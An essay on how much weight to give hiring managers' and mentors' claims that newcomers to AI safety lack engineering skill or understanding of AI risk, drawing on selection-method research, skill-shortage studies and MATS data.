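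Some people improved and others did worse for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so not all of the change in ratings was error. The later rating was also one person's opinion, often formed after looking up what someone had done since. But the researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, and people tend to remember having expected what later happened, so the true first impressions may have been even less accurate.

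The people who had seemed most promising mostly stayed where they were or fell slightly, while the least promising varied more and tended to rise. This happens whenever ratings are noisy, because some people rated at the top were lucky and some at the bottom were unlucky. The researcher concluded that they were bad at spotting great people from a single meeting.

Knowing someone longer makes testimony about them more reliable, but less than one might expect. Beth Barnes, who went on to run the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, felt uncertain about most hiring decisions even after extended work trials. Candidates seemed to do better or worse depending on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. Barnes herself spent most of one research internship stuck on what she thought was a hard algorithmic problem but was a bug she had introduced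 at the start. She concluded that she was unsuited to technical research. Later, at a bootcamp, she programmed alongside people with a good reputation for engineering and found that she wasn't much slower than some of them. A manager who had seen only the internship could reasonably have said that she couldn't engineer.

Statements about newcomers in general can be more reliable than judgements of individuals, because errors partly cancel out when averaged, though this takes many people. If a researcher with impressions this noisy has met ten people from each route, noise alone would give the difference between the two averages a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. That would hide all but a very large difference. With the 115 cases that 23 managers could supply, split evenly between the routes, the margin would be about half a point.

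Averaging many managers' opinions does not remove an error they all share. If they have all met only people who passed a coding test, or all take fluent talk as a sign of understanding, they will be wrong in the same direction. Mentors' scores for different qualities also tend to rise and fall together, so a complaint about one quality may partly reflect the mentor's overall opinion of the person. Many safety researchers think much of some colleagues' work is useless or even harmful, and a mentor who thinks this of a research area may report that a student who likes it lacks taste.

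### What interviews and supervisors can predict

Psychologists have studied these problems in ordinary jobs for decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of many kinds of selection, in which supervisors' ratings were usually the measure of performance. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at only about 0.52 to 0.60. One analysis cited in the review gives 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones. If research is like other complex jobs, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging five supervisors' ratings, but a fellow usually has one main mentor.

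*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different methods predict job performance. The table gives the correlation for some of them, beside the values Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. The last column converts correlation into the chance that the better scorer of two applicants is also the better worker, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

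| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Value that about nine in ten settings exceed | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

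The newer estimates are lower mainly because earlier researchers corrected too strongly for range restriction. They took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants and followed the people hired. But about 80% of the studies they were correcting had tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired by some other method, so there was much less to correct.

The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth disputed this, replying that restriction can also matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but only for cases where an employer had hired 10% of applicants or fewer using a measure that correlated above 0.70 with the one under study. They thought such cases too rare to change the averages. A fellowship that accepts 6% of applicants meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if its admission decisions follow one measure very closely.

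Whoever is right, an impression from an informal conversation is weak evidence about someone's work. Employers can do much better by combining methods. Across the combinations of five common measures that Sackett and colleagues tried, the average correlation with job performance was 0.47. So when a manager says that newcomers lack engineering skill, it matters whether she has chatted with them, given them all the same task, or worked with them for six months.

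Sackett and colleagues also found that methods that sample the job itself tend to predict job performance better than tests of general traits such as personality. The same may be true of testimony. "Four of the last six people I hired could not find their way around our codebase" is closer to a work sample than "newcomers lack taste", and it is easier to check. The research is less useful for judging referrals, which employers in AI safety trust most, and Sackett and colleagues' table has no entry for references.

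### What employers say and what they do

Economists who study skill shortages compare what employers report with how long their jobs stay unfilled. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Andrew Weaver and a colleague surveyed a nationally representative sample of American manufacturers. They estimated that a lack of skills might explain vacancies at no more than 16% to 25% of the plants, whereas other surveys had reported more than 60% to 70%.

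The gap was similar for IT help desks, whose work is closer to software. The Illinois News Bureau reports that only 11% to 15% of them had vacancy patterns that might indicate persistent trouble hiring. Weaver (2022), in *Who Has Trouble Hiring?*, also found that such trouble was not associated with how much technical skill the work demanded.

These results are a reason to doubt broad complaints, but AI safety may be an exception. *Skill demands and mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (2017) found that plants were most likely to have long vacancies if they belonged to an industrial cluster or needed highly specialised skills. Weak local supply of workers did not predict long vacancies. The paper's preferred explanation is that employers, workers and training bodies fail to communicate and coordinate. AI safety has small clusters around London and San Francisco and needs very specialised people,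 so its hiring problems may well be real even if most manufacturers exaggerate theirs. But more courses might not solve them if capable people and employers still can't recognise each other, a problem the experienced professionals described.

Employers can also mean different things by a shortage. In *What Makes Hiring Difficult?*, Bertheau, Larsen and Zhao asked Danish firms what kept them from hiring when they might need people. More than two-thirds agreed that skill shortages were an obstacle, but a third also named labour costs or the time it takes to find or train candidates. In a later version of the study, Bertheau and colleagues found that difficulty finding and training people discouraged hiring as much as labour costs did, and affected young and small firms most. Most AI safety organisations are young and small, so they would probably find hiring hard whatever newcomers lacked.

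Donovan and Stoll (2022), in *Skills Gaps*, a report for the US Congress, note that low wages or poor working conditions may account for some or all of the unfilled posts that people cite as evidence of a skills gap. Small AI safety organisations can't match technology companies' salaries, so when they report a lack of senior engineers, part of the problem may be the salary they offer.

In AI safety, the published interviews contain little about how long posts stay open, whom employers hired, or why they rejected the others. All three would help, though each can mislead:

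- *Vacancy length.* A long vacancy may mean that nobody suitable applied, or only that the hiring process is slow. Leaving a post empty is costly, at least for companies. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Job Vacancies Hurt a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that when French firms took twice as long to fill a vacancy, their profits fell by 3%. An employer who leaves a post open for a year without changing the salary or the requirements may need it filled less urgently than it claims.

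- *Hires made.* These show what an employer will accept. Anthropic's early engineering hires suggest that it valued engineering more than risk context for those jobs, and MATS mentors' choices seemed to give machine-learning engineering little weight. But employers can choose only among the people who apply, and mentors may take engineering for granted once applicants have passed a screen.

- *Reasons for rejection.* Notes that interviewers make at the time are probably the best evidence, since they concern one person and one decision. What employers tell candidates is less useful, because they may be polite or may simply have had a better applicant. At least one organisation rejected a good candidate through a clerical error and later hired them.

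### What testimony is good for

Managers are still reliable about some things, and they are often the only people who know what a job involves. No published test measures whether an engineer can tell when quick, disposable code will do and when the code has to last, or whether they can notice that an AI agent has produced a badly designed program that still runs. Managers learn that these abilities matter by dealing with the consequences when someone lacks them.

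Managers also notice changes before anyone collects data on them. Teichman's interviewees could immediately describe what coding agents had done to their teams, while a study of that change would have taken months to design. A single honest account is enough to show that something happens, such as an employer screening candidates by vocabulary.

People are probably most reliable about what they did and saw, less reliable about why it happened, and least reliable about the field as a whole. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for a confused answer about risk is likely to be right about the rejection. She may have mistaken nervousness for confusion, and she has little basis for saying how many newcomers would have answered the same way.

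### A way to weigh a report

Someone who hears that newcomers lack something could go through these steps:

1. *Make the claim specific.* Establish who lacks what, at what stage, and compared with whom. "Newcomers can't engineer" could be about a student who has finished a reading course or a fellow about to join a large company.

2. *Find out what the speaker saw.* Months of shared work count for more than a standard task, which counts for more than a conversation. A view of the field at second hand counts for little.

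3. *List the filters.* If those people had already passed a test of the quality in question, the complaint probably understates the problem among newcomers in general. If the filters tested only other things, the quality may seem unusually scarce by comparison.

4. *Count the independent speakers.* Ask for numbers and for dissenting views, and treat people who work together or have read the same post as fewer than they appear.

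5. *Consider what the speaker gains.* Give less weight to a claim that helps them raise money, recruit staff or fill a course, and more to a claim that doesn't.

6. *Compare words with actions.* Look at whom the speaker hired, how long posts stayed empty, what they paid, and why they rejected people.

7. *Look for another explanation and a measurement.* An employer may lack time to teach what newcomers could easily learn. If anyone has tested the newcomers, the test should usually carry more weight than the impression, provided it measures the same thing.

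8. *Give a probability to each version of the claim,* and decide what evidence would change it.

The first step has to come first, but the others are ordered mostly for convenience. People who disagree about newcomers are often talking about different newcomers.

### "Newcomers cannot engineer"

The most direct witnesses are employers who have tried to hire engineers for safety work, such as Jones in 2021 and Teichman's interviewees in late 2025. They had seen applications and often the work itself. Jones was recruiting at the time, and so had an interest in making the complaint. Teichman's employer, MATS, had less of an interest, because it mainly provides mentored research and the complaint implies that its fellows need something else too.

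Hiring supports the complaint for some jobs, since large companies probably wouldn't fill so many safety roles with their own engineers if fellowship alumni could do the work equally well. The complaint has less support for research fellowships, since MATS's coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings. But a general coding test is a poor guide to how well someone works with code written by hundreds of other people.

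The claim should therefore be split into parts. The probabilities below are judgements, and someone who gave more weight to the small MATS samples could reasonably move them by 10 or 15 percentage points.

- *People who enter selective fellowships cannot program well enough to run experiments.* This is probably false as a general claim (about 15% likely). Mentors choose these fellows after tests and interviews, and most go on to do experimental work.

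- *Newcomers without years of industry experience struggle in large codebases and when checking what coding agents produce.* This is probably true (about 85%). Employers in different organisations report it from experience, and their hiring fits. A test in which candidates had to find faults in an agent's code could change this estimate quickly.

- *People from the community route build worse than people from the outreach route with the same years of experience.* This is close to an even bet (about 55%). Routes that select for different qualities would produce such a gap, but no manager has reported comparing people in this way. In MATS's ninth cohort, fellows with referees from safety organisations got slightly higher ratings than the others, though the ratings covered more than engineering.

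The managers' testimony is evidence of a real gap in engineering, but mainly between beginners and experienced engineers, and a bootcamp could close only part of it.

### "Newcomers do not understand the risks"

Here the witnesses have seen less and, in BlueDot's case, have more at stake. Gergo's argument that skilled outsiders fail early because they lack context depends on employers' judgements in the first stages of hiring, which are often short conversations or written answers. Employers can confuse vocabulary with understanding at these stages, and those who have mostly hired from one community may not notice the difference.

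Other testimony is more convincing. Teichman's interviewees wanted researchers to better understand the field as a whole, and yams and colleagues think that good judgement about AI risk takes long practice. Both groups were probably describing people who had already been selected for some knowledge of AI risk. If those people still lack depth, newcomers in general probably have even less.

Mentors tended to shortlist applicants who agreed with MATS's ranking of AI risks. This suggests that mentors value an understanding of those risks, though they could have been selecting for general ability as much as for that understanding.

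For this claim there is at least one relevant measurement, Field's survey, though it covers machine-learning researchers in general and not recruits. The different versions of the claim come out as follows:

- *Most machine-learning researchers outside the field do not know its main ideas well.* This is very likely true (about 90%), mainly because of Field's survey and Gates's interviews. The testimony of hiring managers adds little.

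- *People who come through outreach still lack risk context when they start safety work.* This is more likely than not (about 65%). The advice to begin with technical problems and leave out extinction would tend to produce that result, but some people read a great deal before they change jobs, and nobody has tested them on arrival.

- *Many fellows know the arguments but cannot yet use them to choose research.* This is also more likely than not (about 60%). Several interviewees describe something like it, but a mentor would find it hard to separate from poor taste or a disagreement about which research matters.

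- *A short introductory course would supply most of what employers miss.* This is probably false for researchers (about 20%), since the remaining gap is one of judgement. It is more plausible for an experienced lawyer or operations manager.

An interviewer could test the second and third versions with little effort. She could ask newcomers from both routes to read a plan for a safety experiment with a hidden flaw, such as using the same detector to train a model and to check it afterwards. People who know the arguments well should be able to explain, in whatever words they choose, why the result would be misleading. If managers had predicted who would notice the flaw, the accuracy of their predictions would also show how much weight their testimony deserves.
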